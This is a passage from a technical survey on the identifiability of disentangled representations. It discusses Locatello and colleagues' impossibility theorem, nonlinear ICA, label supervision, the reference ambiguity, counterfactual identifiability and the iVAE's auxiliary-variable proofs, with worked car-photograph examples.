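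Every step except the third acts on each coordinate separately, so all the mixing comes from $A$. By the chain rule, $\partial f_i/\partial u_j$ is $A_{ij}$ multiplied by positive numbers. Since $A_{ij}$ is nonzero, the derivative is too.

With two uniform factors and a rotation by 45 degrees, the calculation looks like this:

| Original factors | As Gaussians | After rotation | New variables |
|---|---|---|---|
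| (0.90, 0.50) | (1.28, 0) | (0.91, 0.91) | (0.82, 0.82) |
| (0.90, 0.90) | (1.28, 1.28) | (0, 1.81) | (0.50, 0.97) |

Only the second factor differs between the two rows, but both new variables change. Across the whole dataset, the new variables still fill the square evenly.

Locatello and colleagues get infinitely many maps by using $A = I - 2vv^\top$, where $v$ is a vector of length 1. This is a reflection, which preserves distances just as a rotation does. A number $\alpha$ between 0 and 0.5 sets the entries of $v$, and each value of $\alpha$ gives a different $f$.

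### From the map to the impossibility

Two worlds can produce the same photographs in the same proportions from different factors. In the first, the true factors are $z$ and the generator is $G$. In the second, the true factors are $\tilde z = f(z)$, where $f$ is invertible and mixes the factors, and the generator applies $f^{-1}$ and then $G$. A method trained only on the photographs learns the same code in both worlds, so if that code separates the factors of the first, it mixes those of the second.

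More unlabelled data cannot separate the factors. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020) contrasts this with supervised learning, where even a simple nearest-neighbour classifier converges to the right answer as the data grow without limit.

The theorem requires factors that are independent and have a density. Camera height qualifies, but a discrete factor such as car type does not. Locatello and colleagues expect a similar result for dependent factors but don't prove one.

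Block-identifiability allows mixing within the residual subspace, but not between $s$ and $r$. Labels restrict mixing between $s$ and $r$ but don't eliminate it, because the residual code can still rotate differently for each label value.

### Why linear mixtures escape

Statisticians had met this obstacle earlier in independent component analysis (ICA), which tries to recover independent signals from mixtures of them, such as individual voices from recordings of several people talking at once. In linear ICA, the recordings are $x = As$, where the signals $s$ and the invertible matrix $A$ are both unknown. Gaussian signals can't be recovered, because rotating independent Gaussian signals of equal variance gives another set of independent Gaussian signals that fits the recordings equally well. But if at most one signal is Gaussian, the recordings determine all the signals up to their order,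 sign and scale.

Hyvärinen and colleagues give a short proof, and the case of two signals is enough to see how it works. Rescaling and decorrelating the recordings first leaves only a rotation by some angle $\theta$ to find. Then

$$s_1 = x_1\cos\theta + x_2\sin\theta, \qquad s_2 = -x_1\sin\theta + x_2\cos\theta.$$

Let $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ be the log-densities of the two signals. Because the signals are independent, the log-density of the recordings is $\ell_1(s_1) + \ell_2(s_2)$. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ were also independent, this would split into a function of $x_1$ plus a function of $x_2$, and differentiating it once by each variable would give zero:

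$$\sin\theta\cos\theta\,\big[\ell_1''(s_1) - \ell_2''(s_2)\big] = 0.$$

Either $\theta$ is a multiple of 90 degrees, in which case nothing is mixed, or the bracket is zero for every pair of values. In the second case, since $s_1$ and $s_2$ vary freely, both second derivatives must equal the same constant. Both log-densities are then quadratic, which is true only of Gaussians. Mixtures of non-Gaussian signals are therefore never independent of each other, so an algorithm that searches for independent components will find the signals.

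This argument depends on the mixing being linear. The first two steps of the theorem's construction change the shape of a signal's distribution before it is mixed with another, which a linear map can't do. So in the nonlinear case, non-Gaussian factors are no easier to recover than Gaussian ones.

The French mathematician Georges Darmois had already shown in the 1950s how to build false independent components. Take two pixels with brightness $x_1$ and $x_2$. Keep $x_1$ as the first component. For the second, take the percentile of $x_2$ among all photographs with the same value of $x_1$:

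$$g(x_1, x_2) = P(X_2 \le x_2 \mid X_1 = x_1).$$

This percentile is uniform between 0 and 1 for every value of $x_1$, so it is independent of $x_1$. The same procedure works for a third pixel, given the first two, and so on. The first observed variable would then always be one of the independent components, which Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Morioka (2023) call "absurd" in *Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis for Principled Disentanglement in Unsupervised Deep Learning*. The starting point is also arbitrary, since any smooth function of the pixels could replace $x_1$.

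Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1998), in *On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis*, showed that the problem always has infinitely many solutions if the mixing functions are unrestricted, and explained how to construct families of them. Researchers usually cite the 1999 journal version. According to Hyvärinen's annotated list of papers, *Publications*, that version also proposes an identifiable model, obtained by "strongly restricting the nonlinearity".

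Hyvärinen and colleagues describe the theorem of Locatello and colleagues as a slight variation on Darmois's construction. Locatello and colleagues acknowledge the earlier work and see their main novelty as constructing two sets of factors that are completely entangled with each other. That seems fair. Darmois's construction starts from the observed variables, and its first component may depend on a single pixel. Locatello and colleagues' construction starts from the true factors and mixes all of them, which is closer to what would worry a user of a disentangled code.

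### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem applies to arbitrary generators and guarantees that a rival to $G$ exists, but the rival may be contrived. In the photograph example, the rival has to recover height and brightness from two blended inputs before rendering anything. A learning method that favours simpler decoders might avoid it. Locatello and colleagues accept this point, writing that the result "does not necessarily mean it is an impossible endeavour in practice". Real data may have structure that a suitable inductive bias can exploit.

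In 2018, Locatello and colleagues tested whether the methods of the time had such a bias. They compared six methods, all VAEs with an extra constraint. The β-VAE puts more weight on the KL term, and AnnealedVAE gradually relaxes a limit on how much information the code can carry. FactorVAE and β-TCVAE penalise dependence between the coordinates of the code, while two versions of DIP-VAE push the covariance of the code towards the identity matrix. They trained each method at six constraint strengths, with 50 random seeds, on seven sets of simple images, for a total of 12,600 models with the same network architecture. Because the true factors were known, they could score how well each code separated them, using six measures.

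On average, the choice of method explained only 37% of the variance in these scores. Method and strength together explained 59%, and the remaining 41% came from the random seed. On Cars3D, a set of car images, a lucky run with a bad setting often beat an unlucky run with a good one.

Locatello and colleagues found no way to recognise the good runs without labels. Neither the reconstruction error, the KL term nor the full VAE bound reliably predicted the separation scores. They also tried choosing the method and strength on one dataset and reusing them on another. The chosen setting did at least as well as a randomly selected model in 59.3% of trials, or 54.9% if the measure of separation also changed. With the same dataset and measure but a new seed, it did so in 80.7% of trials.

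As intended, strengthening the constraints generally made the coordinates of the randomly sampled codes less correlated. But people normally use the encoder's mean as the representation, and the correlations between its coordinates generally increased, except in the first version of DIP-VAE, which penalises those correlations directly.

Locatello and colleagues later expanded the study to more than 14,000 models and eight datasets and reached the same conclusions. The results are consistent with the theorem but don't follow from it. Large differences between random seeds could mean that the objective barely distinguishes good codes from bad ones, or that training gets stuck in different local optima, and the scores can't distinguish these explanations. All six methods also share a Gaussian prior and an architecture, so the study is evidence about only one family of models.

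### Why the VAEs sometimes succeeded

Some runs did separate the factors well, even though rotating the code does not change the VAE's prior. This is because the encoder in a standard VAE adds independent noise to each coordinate of the code. If the amounts of noise differ, rotating the code makes the noise correlated across coordinates, and the encoder cannot produce correlated noise. A rotated code therefore gets a worse value of the training objective.

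*Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)* (2018) presents evidence that using independent noise for each coordinate in the encoder pushes the VAE towards codes whose coordinates change the image in perpendicular directions, at least for small changes. This is a local version of what PCA does. When the researchers let the encoder use correlated noise, the objective became symmetric under rotation and the preference disappeared. Across repeated runs of the same β-VAE, the codes closest to having perpendicular directions also had the highest separation scores.

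The model's bias helps only if the true factors are aligned in the same way. Zietlow, Rolínek and Martius (2021), in *Demystifying Inductive Biases for β-VAE Based Architectures*, show that they are in the standard datasets. They then altered each image slightly, which changed the variance a little but left the factors intact. The leading VAE methods no longer separated the factors, while a non-VAE method did as well as before. This is strong evidence that the earlier successes depended on a property of the test images. A user with new, unlabelled data would have no direct way to check for that property.

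### Proofs for restricted generators

Later theoretical work has mostly looked for conditions that exclude the rival generators. Horan, Richardson and Weiss, in *When is Unsupervised Disentanglement Possible?*, prove that unlabelled data are enough if the factors are non-Gaussian and the generator preserves small distances. Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026), in *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, write that their results "challenge the prevailing impossibility claims". But their proof is compatible with the theorem, because it assumes that different factors always change the data in directions at right angles, along with some further conditions. When the factors are independent, the proof also requires that at most one is Gaussian, because if two Gaussian factors change the image by equal amounts at right angles, the pair produced by the original rotation does too.

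*Beyond ICA* (Wu, 2026) allows generators made of many linear pieces, even with jumps between them, and factors that follow a mixture of Gaussians. It requires, among other conditions, that no linear change of the factors, with or without a shift, maps the mixture onto itself. A single standard Gaussian fails this condition, because every rotation maps it onto itself.

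## What do labels determine, and what do they leave open?

Labels rule out many of the rival models that unlabelled data allow, but how many depends on what the supervised subspace can hold. In the simplest case, the supervised code $s$ is the label itself, so for the car photographs it is either "van" or "hatchback". In most deep models, $s$ is a vector of continuous numbers from which a small predictor infers the label, and the vector can also hold other information. Labels guarantee less than people have often assumed even when the code equals the label, and they guarantee less still when the code can hold other information.

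### Consistency and restrictiveness for groups of factors

Shu and colleagues define consistency and restrictiveness for groups of factors as well as single factors. Here $z_i$ is the part of the code meant for factor $i$, $I$ is a group of factors, and $-I$ is all the others. As before, $d$ is the decoder and $e^*$ is an oracle that reads the true factors off an image.

To test consistency, draw $z_I$ once and then draw the rest of the code twice, independently, from its distribution given $z_I$. The group is consistent, written $C(I)$, if the oracle's reading of its factors never changes:

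$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert e^*_I(d(z_I, z_{-I})) - e^*_I(d(z_I, z'_{-I}))\big\rVert^2 = 0.$$

For restrictiveness, $R(I)$, draw $z_{-I}$ once and $z_I$ twice. Now all the other factors must stay fixed:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert e^*_{-I}(d(z_I, z_{-I})) - e^*_{-I}(d(z'_I, z_{-I}))\big\rVert^2 = 0.$$

A group is disentangled if it has both properties. Shu and colleagues use these definitions to derive rules for when a property of some groups implies that other groups have it too.

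| Rule | Statement |
|---|---|
| Complement | $C(I)$ holds exactly when $R(-I)$ holds |
| Union | $C(I)$ and $C(J)$ imply $C(I \cup J)$, and likewise for $R$ |
| Intersection | $C(I)$ and $C(J)$ imply $C(I \cap J)$, and likewise for $R$ |
| Full disentanglement | If every single factor is consistent, every single factor is also restrictive, and the reverse |

The complement rule follows from the two formulas, because swapping the groups turns one into the other. The union rule for restrictiveness needs an extra condition. Suppose that two parts of the code, $z_1$ and $z_2$, are always either both low or both high, and that a third factor is 0 in the low cluster and 1 in the high one. Changing either part alone keeps the code in the same cluster, so both are restrictive. Changing them together can change the third factor, so their union is not restrictive. Shu and colleagues exclude such cases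 by assuming that small steps, each changing only one group, can connect any two codes without passing through combinations that never occur. The intersection rule for consistency needs the same assumption, because the complement rule turns it into the union rule for restrictiveness.

The last rule follows from the others. If every factor except factor 1 is consistent, the union rule gives $C(-1)$. The complement rule turns this into $R(1)$, which means that factor 1 is restrictive.

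### What matching the labels guarantees

Suppose that training succeeds completely. The model draws a type $s$ and a residual $r$ and renders the image $d(s,r)$, and the pair of image and $s$ has exactly the same distribution as a real photograph with its label. Theorem 1 of Shu and colleagues proves that $s$ is then consistent with the type. For real photographs, the difference between the oracle's reading of the type and the label is always zero. The generated pairs have the same distribution, so the difference must be zero for them too:

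$$e^*_{\text{type}}(d(s,r)) = s.$$

The right-hand side doesn't contain $r$, so the type of the rendered car can't change when only $r$ does.

If the encoder exactly inverts the decoder, it recovers $s$ from every generated image, and so it must recover the label from every real photograph. The supervised code of a photograph therefore equals its label and contains nothing about the viewpoint beyond what can be inferred from the label.

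Weaker supervision gives the same guarantee. Pairs of images that share the factor are enough. For a factor with an order, such as size, knowing which of two images has more of it is also enough.

The complement rule implies that changing $r$ never changes the type. The restrictiveness of $s$ is still missing, and Theorem 2 proves that supervising the type alone can't guarantee it. A guarantee here means that the method must succeed for every data-generating process the theory allows, not only when its networks happen to suit the data.

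The proof is a counterexample with three factors. The labelled factor is an angle, uniform between 0 and $2\pi$, and the two unlabelled factors are the coordinates of a point spread evenly over a disc. An "image" is simply the three numbers. The rival decoder passes the angle through unchanged but also rotates the disc by that angle:

$$d(z_1,z_2,z_3) = (z_1,\; z_2\cos z_1 - z_3\sin z_1,\; z_2\sin z_1 + z_3\cos z_1).$$

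An evenly filled disc stays evenly filled when rotated by any angle, so images and labels have exactly the right joint distribution. But if the residual code stays at $(0.6, 0)$ while the labelled code moves from 0 to a quarter turn, the point moves from $(0.6, 0)$ to $(0, 0.6)$, so editing only the labelled factor also changes both unlabelled factors.

Labelling more factors helps separate the labelled factors only from one another. In an appendix, Shu and colleagues add a nuisance variable for everything that nobody can measure or pair up, such as the background of a photograph. If all the other factors have supervision, no labelled code can change another labelled factor. But their adapted definition of restrictiveness still lets a labelled code change the nuisance variable. So if the residual subspace holds exactly this remainder, supervising the other factors doesn't rule out labelled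 codes changing it.

### A viewpoint code that is mirrored for one type of car

Szabó and colleagues had described the same gap in 2017 and called it the reference ambiguity. In their example, the viewpoint $v$ is an angle, uniform on $[-\pi, \pi]$, and there are two equally common car types, $c = 0$ and $c = 1$. Type and viewpoint are independent. The ideal codes are $s = c$ and $r = v$. The rival keeps $s = c$ but uses

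$$r = v(2c - 1),$$

which is $v$ for one type and $-v$ for the other. Its decoder computes $r(2s-1)$, which gives back $v$ because $(2c-1)^2 = 1$, and then renders the car.

Every term of the split objective is at its best possible value. The supervised code is the label, and the reconstruction is exact. For both types, $r$ is uniform on the same interval, so $r$ and $s$ are independent and an independence penalty is zero. A classifier could not predict the type from $r$ better than chance.

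A photograph of type 1 from 60 degrees has $s = 1$ and $r = 60°$. If only $s$ is changed, the decoder renders type 0 from $-60$ degrees, so the car turns through 120 degrees as well as changing type. The average squared change in viewpoint from redrawing $s$ is $2\pi^2/3$ squared radians, the same as the average squared difference in viewpoint between two unrelated photographs. By this measure, the edit preserves none of the viewpoint.

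The encoder's supervised code is uncontaminated, but its residual code $r$ changes with the car type. If the real camera stays at 60 degrees and one car is replaced with the other, $r$ changes from 60 to $-60$. *Understanding Degeneracies and Ambiguities in Attribute Transfer*, a follow-up paper by Szabó, Hu and colleagues, stresses that such a code is a function of the car type yet statistically independent of it. No statistical constraint on the codes can therefore distinguish them from the true factors.

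The example doesn't depend on the uniform distribution. Szabó and colleagues prove that two equally likely viewpoints are enough, because an encoder can swap them for some car types and not for others. Their labels indicate only which images show the same car. Complete type labels wouldn't help either, because they don't specify which view of a van corresponds to which view of a hatchback, and the mirrored model reproduces the images together with their types.

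### Counterfactual questions have the same gap

Changing the type while keeping everything else amounts to a counterfactual question: what would this photograph have shown if the car had been a van? Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman (2023), in *Counterfactual (Non-)identifiability of Learned SCMs*, study such questions for structural causal models, which describe each variable as a function of its known causes and a hidden residual. In their example, a cause $T$ is 0 or 1, the residual $U$ is uniform between 0 and 1, and the outcome is

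$$Y = U \text{ if } T = 1, \qquad Y = U - 1 \text{ if } T = 0.$$

A rival model replaces $U - 1$ with $-U$. Both expressions are uniform between $-1$ and 0, so the models fit any dataset equally well. Suppose we observe $T = 0$ and $Y = -0.3$. In the original model, $U$ was 0.7, so $Y$ would have been 0.7 if $T$ had been 1, but in the rival model, $U$ was 0.3 and $Y$ would have been 0.3.

For mechanisms that are invertible in $U$, Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman prove that the data determine all counterfactuals exactly when every model that fits recovers the same residual, up to an invertible change that does not depend on $T$. In a split representation, an invertible change of coordinates, such as measuring the viewpoint clockwise instead of anticlockwise, is harmless if it is the same for every car type but becomes leakage if it differs between types.

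If the residual is a single number and the outcome always rises with it, only one solution remains. Nasr-Esfahany, Alizadeh and Shah (2023), in *Counterfactual Identifiability of Bijective Causal Models*, give a version of this result and show that, without monotonicity, independence between the residual and the known causes is not enough to leave only one solution. When the residual consists of two or more numbers, Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman construct a rival for almost any mechanism by making the residual Gaussian and rotating it only for some values of $T$. *Counterfactual identifiability beyond global monotonicity* (2026) examines what further agreement between models is needed when monotonicity fails.

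### When the supervised code has room to spare

If $s$ can hold more than the label, it may no longer be clean even on the encoder side. The label fit depends only on the final prediction, which is a predictor $h$ applied to $s$. Sevetlidis (2026), in *A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning*, formalises what follows from this. Append any other quantity $q(x)$ to the supervised code, and let the predictor ignore it:

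$$s^{+}(x) = (s(x),\, q(x)), \qquad h^{+}(s, q) = h(s).$$

If the predictor ignores $q$, adding $q$ to the representation changes neither the predictions nor the label fit, even when $q$ is the viewpoint. Sevetlidis proves that good predictions establish a property of a representation only if the representation has that property in every allowed representation-predictor pair that gives the same predictions. Good predictions therefore don't establish compression, invariance or the absence of irrelevant information when the model class permits such additions. In his experiments on Waterbirds, a set of bird images with land or water backgrounds, different constraints led to different representations at similar accuracy.

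This argument covers only the label fit. A split model also has a reconstruction term and perhaps an independence penalty. An appended copy of the viewpoint would make $s$ depend on $r$ if $r$ also contained the viewpoint. To satisfy all three terms, a rival must exchange information between the subspaces rather than copy it.

Suppose that $s$ is the length of a car relative to the average and $t$ is the height of the camera, both independent standard normals. The label records only whether the car is longer or shorter than average, so $y = \operatorname{sign}(s)$. Let $F$ be the distribution function of $|s|$ and $\Phi$ that of $t$. The new codes are

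$$s' = \operatorname{sign}(s)\,F^{-1}(\Phi(t)), \qquad t' = \Phi^{-1}(F(|s|)).$$

The transformation swaps the percentiles of the camera height and $|s|$, and keeps the sign of $s$ unchanged.

| Car length $s$ | Camera height $t$ | Supervised code $s'$ | Residual code $t'$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | −0.5 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| 2.0 | −0.5 | 0.40 | 1.69 |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.02 | 0.48 |
| −1.0 | −0.5 | −0.40 | 0.48 |

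Making a long car longer does not change the supervised code $s'$, but raising the camera changes it from 0.40 to 1.02. The sign of $s'$ still gives the label without error, and its magnitude depends only on the unlabelled attribute.

The new pair has the same distribution as the old one. The sign of a standard normal is independent of its size, so $\operatorname{sign}(s)$, $|s|$ and $t$ are independent. The size of $s'$ comes from $t$ but has the distribution of $|s|$, and its sign is random and independent of that size, so $s'$ is a standard normal. The residual $t'$ is also a standard normal and depends only on $|s|$, which does not affect $s'$, so the two codes are independent. Applying the same formulas to $(s', t')$ returns $(s, t)$, so a decoder can undo the exchange and reconstruct every photograph.

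A better objective removed the linear leak in supervised PCA. Here, however, the true and exchanged codes score equally well on label fit, reconstruction and independence, so no weighting of these terms favours the true codes. Correlation checks could also miss the problem. The correlation of $s'$ with the true length is $2/\pi$, or about 0.64, and with the camera height it is exactly zero, even though the magnitude of $s'$ completely determines the camera height.

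Finer labels give a model less freedom in what the supervised code represents, but only a label that records the exact length removes that freedom. With ten length classes instead of two, a model can still swap the percentiles of length and camera height within each class. The supervised code then stays close to the true length, but its position within the class gives the camera height.

Neural networks compute continuous functions, and Shu and colleagues also assume continuity in their proofs. This rules out the complete exchange, because a car just above average length and one just below it get supervised codes of opposite sign, which can be far apart. But length and camera height can still mix continuously. If we plot the percentile of $|s|$ against the percentile of $t$, the data fill a square evenly. The largest disc that fits in the square holds 79% of the data. We can then rotate each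 point in the disc about the centre, by an angle that shrinks to zero at the edge. Rotation preserves area, so the points still fill the square evenly, and there is no jump at the edge because points outside the disc don't move.

Joy, Schmon and Torr (2020), in *Capturing Label Characteristics in VAEs*, argue that a supervised code should hold more than the label. For a face, it should capture the characteristics that make the person look young, and not just their age. Their model keeps the labels separate from the richer codes that predict them, which allows smoother edits and more varied generated images. This goal seems reasonable, but it makes leakage harder to define. In the car example, exact length is a characteristic of the label "long" and camera height is not, but we can't use the labels to distinguish a code that holds exact length from one that holds camera height.

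Sevetlidis points out that restrictions on the model can restore identifiability. A narrow code may have no room for extra information. Another restriction is to require the predictor to give different outputs for different codes. Moving the camera then changes $s$ only if it changes the prediction, which anyone can check from the model's outputs. Such a code is the label or prediction in another form, so this solves the encoder's problem but still allows the mirrored viewpoint.

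### The shortcut problem

In the mirrored model, both codes do useful work. A cruder failure, which Szabó and colleagues call the shortcut problem, is that one code carries everything. They train an autoencoder on two photographs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, of the same car. It has to reconstruct $x_1$ from the viewpoint code of $x_1$ and the type code of $x_2$. The intention is for the type to come from the type code, but the encoder can put a complete description of $x_1$ into the viewpoint code, and the decoder can ignore the other input. If the viewpoint code then comes from a photograph $x_3$ of a different car, the result is

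$$d\big(s(x_1),\, r(x_3)\big) = x_3,$$

when it should be the car in $x_1$ from the angle of $x_3$.

A narrower viewpoint code has no room for a complete description of the image, but finding the right width takes trial and error. Szabó and colleagues prefer to add a discriminator, a network trained to distinguish real pairs of images from fake ones. A real pair consists of two photographs of the same car. A fake pair consists of $x_1$ and the image decoded from the type code of $x_1$ and the viewpoint code of $x_3$. If the decoder ignores the type code, the fake pair shows two different cars, which the discriminator can detect. If training works perfectly, real and fake pairs have the same distribution, so both images in a fake pair must show the same car, and the decoder must be using the type code.

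The experiment used ShapeNet, a collection of 3D models, with about 3,000 cars for training and 300 for testing, each rendered from 24 angles. Without the discriminator, swapping worked when the viewpoint code had two numbers but got worse when it had 16 or 128. Adding the discriminator made the images equally good at all three sizes.

The shortcut is a fault of the training objective. Reconstruction never requires a code from one car to work with a code from another, and the discriminator adds that requirement. The discriminator doesn't fix the reference ambiguity, because a mirrored decoder that receives codes from two different photographs still produces the right car, from an angle that is just as common as the correct one.

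### Why trained models often do better than the guarantee

In the experiments, trained models mostly did not end up with mirrored or rotated codes, even though many such codes fit the data perfectly.

Shu and colleagues trained generative adversarial networks, in which a generator learns to produce images that a discriminator can't distinguish from real ones. They supervised one factor at a time and then trained an encoder to invert each generator. They scored every factor for consistency and restrictiveness, each between 0 and 1. The property their theory guarantees was generally strongest for the supervised factor. This pattern did not hold in one of six tests of the intersection rule, and they traced the exception to a network setting under which training failed to match the distribution.

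Shu and colleagues' most surprising result is that the scores for the two properties were strongly correlated, even though neither property implies the other and each model aimed at only one property of one factor. They trained 864 models on the simple scenes of Shapes3D, covering four kinds of supervision for each of the six factors with 32 network settings, plus the six intersection tests with 16 settings each. They attribute the correlation to the models' inductive bias but leave the reason open. They suspect that it has misled many researchers, including Kingma and colleagues, into believing that labels on a factor are enough to disentangle it. If they are right, the digits that kept their handwriting when the class changed would be evidence about the networks and the data, not about what labels can do.

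Part of the correlation may arise because most of the 864 models were supervised on a factor other than the one being scored, and a code that has little to do with a factor tends to score badly on both properties. The bias was also incomplete. In further tests on all five image sets, models trained for restrictiveness often scored higher on it than models trained for consistency, and models trained for both usually did well on both. Among more than 10,000 existing models trained without labels, Shu and colleagues found one in which each value of the colour code always gave the same object colour, but changing the code also changed the object's shape. In another, changing the colour code changed only the colour, but the same value gave different colours in different scenes.

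The results of Szabó and colleagues depend on the data. With ShapeNet cars on a white background, the viewpoint transferred correctly in all the models. When they put random photographs behind the same cars, most cars still had the right viewpoint, but some faced the wrong way. They suggest that this may be because the images were more complex. The background differed within each training pair, so the residual code had to hold it along with the viewpoint.

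In their follow-up paper, Szabó and colleagues found no ambiguity for handwritten digits, cartoon characters, faces, birds, cars or motorcycles, but did find it for chairs and boats. Some chairs came out flipped. Large boats shared one convention for the viewpoint, and thinner boats seemed to follow another. The amount of data doesn't explain the difference, since there were 3,500 training chairs and only 300 motorcycles. They judged the results by looking at images and gave no error rates, so they could have missed rare failures in the categories where they found no ambiguity.

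A preference for simple functions would explain much of this pattern. In *The Role of Minimal Complexity Functions in Unsupervised Learning of Semantic Mappings*, Galanti, Wolf and Benaim (2017) use the same idea to explain a related puzzle. Networks can learn to turn pictures of handbags into pictures of matching shoes without matched examples, although a mapping from striped bags to chequered shoes could fit the data equally well. Galanti et al. hypothesize that the simplest mapping that fits is usually the meaningful one, and that researchers choose networks just large enough to learn it.

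In their toy example, the task is to map one line segment onto another while keeping the points evenly spread. Infinitely many mappings do this, but a network with two hidden units can represent only two of them, one that preserves the order of the points and one that reverses it. Requiring a simple network therefore rules out the more complicated mappings but not the reversed one, which is the kind of alternative solution that Szabó and colleagues describe.

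A split model has to choose between the two directions for each car type. If the types look alike, using one direction for all of them is simpler because the decoder can render them with similar computation. Large ships and thin boats have less in common, so using the same direction for both saves less computation. This explanation fits the observations, but neither group tested it directly, and the problem Galanti and colleagues studied had no labels or residual codes.

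Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman tested whether networks that fit the same data equally well can give different counterfactual answers. They trained one model to fit the data, then trained another to fit it as well while disagreeing as much as possible with the first model's counterfactual answers. In a simulation with a single residual number and a monotone mechanism, the fit got worse as soon as they encouraged disagreement, as the theory predicts. In a simulation with two residual numbers, the fit stayed good until the average squared disagreement was about as large as the effect of changing the known cause. A network of ordinary size could therefore fit the data well and still give badly wrong counterfactual answers.

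## What extra data make the separation provable?

The mirrored viewpoint and the exchanged car length both fit type-labelled photographs perfectly, so ruling them out requires data that the true factors fit better. Such data can record a circumstance that shifts the distributions of the factors, such as the website each photograph came from. They can also contain pairs of photographs that share some factors, or come from several sources, called domains, that differ in some factors and agree in the rest.

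Nearly all the proofs assume that the factors vary continuously and that the decoder is smooth and invertible. A car type with two values isn't continuous, so most of the examples replace it with continuous traits such as length and width.

### An auxiliary variable that shifts the factors

An ordinary VAE has the same prior for every image, which is why a rotated code can fit just as well. Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, replace it with a prior that depends on a second observed variable $u$. This auxiliary variable can be a class label, a time stamp or, for the cars, the website. Given $u$, the $n$ factors are independent, and each has a distribution of the form

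$$p(z_i\mid u) = \frac{Q_i(z_i)}{Z_i(u)}\exp\Big[\sum_{j=1}^{k} T_{ij}(z_i)\,\lambda_{ij}(u)\Big].$$

The $T_{ij}$ are functions of the factor, such as $z_i$ and $z_i^2$ for a Gaussian, and their weights $\lambda_{ij}(u)$ change with the website. $Q_i$ doesn't depend on $u$, and $Z_i$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The image is $f(z)$ plus noise, where $f$ never maps two codes to the same image. Khemakhem and colleagues call this model the identifiable VAE, or iVAE.

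Their main theorem requires $nk+1$ distinct values of $u$. The differences $\lambda(u_1)-\lambda(u_0), \dots, \lambda(u_{nk})-\lambda(u_0)$, written as columns, must form an invertible matrix $L$. If the factors are Gaussian and both their means and variances change, $k$ is 2, so ten factors need 21 websites.

The noise-free case shows why this works. Compare how probable the same photograph is on two websites. The decoder distorts the space of codes in the same way for both, so its effect cancels, and so does $Q_i$:

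$$\log\frac{p(x\mid u)}{p(x\mid u_0)} = \sum_{i,j} T_{ij}(z_i)\big[\lambda_{ij}(u)-\lambda_{ij}(u_0)\big] + \text{a constant for each } u.$$

Any other model that fits both websites must give the same ratio. Setting the two models' ratios equal for $nk$ comparisons gives $nk$ linear equations. Inverting $L$ then gives $T(z) = A\,\tilde T(\tilde z) + b$, where $\tilde z$ is the other model's code and $A$ is a constant matrix. The two codes can therefore differ only by $A$ and by changes to single coordinates, instead of by any nonlinear mixing.

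Whether $A$ still mixes the factors depends on how they shift. Let $z_1$ be car length and $z_2$ camera height, both Gaussian, and rotate the code by 45 degrees as before. The covariance of the two rotated coordinates is half the difference between the variances of $z_1$ and $z_2$.

| Website | Variance of length | Variance of camera height | Covariance after rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 |
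| B | 4 | 1 | 1.5 |
| C | 1 | 4 | −1.5 |

On websites B and C the rotated coordinates are correlated, which the prior doesn't allow. If only the means differed between websites, the rotated coordinates would be independent on all of them, and the factors could still be mixed. Khemakhem and colleagues prove that $A$ can do no more than reorder the factors if either $k \ge 2$ and the functions are smooth enough, or $k=1$ and $T$ is not monotonic, as with $z^2$. They also prove that mean shifts alone don't rule out mixing for Gaussians of fixed variance.

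When these conditions hold, each factor has its own coordinate, so information can't leak in either direction. The theorem doesn't determine which factor each coordinate represents, but type labels on some photographs could show which coordinates describe the car.

In simulations with five factors and 40 values of $u$, the iVAE's coordinates had an average correlation above 0.95 with the true factors. An ordinary VAE, a β-VAE and a β-TCVAE failed to recover them. Khemakhem and colleagues also compared the iVAE with time-contrastive learning, an older method that trains a classifier to predict $u$ from the data. When one factor was enough to predict $u$, the classifier became accurate without separating the factors. The iVAE, which has to fit the whole distribution, still recovered them.

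In their published paper, Khemakhem and colleagues extended the theorem to discrete observations, which would include raw gene counts. They later found an error in that proof and withdrew the claim, although their experiments still suggest that the factors can be recovered.

### Factors that the variable doesn't shift

Suppose the websites sell different cars but photograph them all in the same way. The weights $\lambda$ for the camera never change, so $L$ has rows of zeros and no inverse. The separation itself fails here, not just the proof. If the camera's height and sideways position are independent standard Gaussians on every website, another model can rotate them by an angle that grows with the length of the car, as in Shu and colleagues' disc example. This model fits the data from every website and keeps viewpoint information out of the length code, but its viewpoint code changes with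 the car's length.

*Concept Modulation Models* (Yi, Lu and colleagues, 2026) treats the general case. In its framework, an attribute, such as the website, selects the distribution of hidden concepts, which then generate the data. If two models fit all the observed attributes, an invertible map $\tau$ takes the concepts of one to those of the other. The paper proves that $\tau$ must preserve the log ratios between attributes, which also appear in the iVAE argument.

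In the running example, $p(c\mid a) \propto q(c)\exp\langle f(a), c\rangle$, so each attribute $a$ tilts the distribution of the concepts $c$ in the direction $f(a)$. If the differences $f(a)-f(a_0)$ span the whole space, $\tau$ is affine, meaning multiplication by a matrix plus a constant. If they span only a subspace, the part of the code in that subspace is determined up to an affine map, but $\tau$ can be arbitrary elsewhere. For websites that differ only in their cars, the viewpoint therefore cannot leak into the car code, but the car can leak into the viewpoint code.

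Using the car type as $u$ has the same limit. The labels can't identify the viewpoint if photographers shoot every type from the same mix of angles, but they do carry information about it if sports cars are shot from lower down. That correlation makes leakage harder to measure, but it helps identify the viewpoint.

Yi and colleagues also ask when models that agree on the observed attributes must agree on new ones. In general they needn't, because a model's output for an unseen attribute can change without affecting the rest. They must agree if the log ratios depend linearly on a known description of the attributes and the new description is a weighted sum of observed ones, with weights that add up to 1. Photographs taken in normal conditions, in rain and at night would then determine the distribution for a rainy night, provided that the effects of rain and darkness don't interact. The proof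 doesn't assume that the factors are separated, so correct predictions for rainy nights wouldn't show that the model had separated them.

### Labels that depend on several factors

In the iVAE, $u$ sets the distribution of the factors. But people usually label a photograph by looking at it, so the factors determine the label. Given such a label, the factors are generally not independent. If people call a car small when its length and width add up to less than some limit, then a long car labelled "small" must be narrow.

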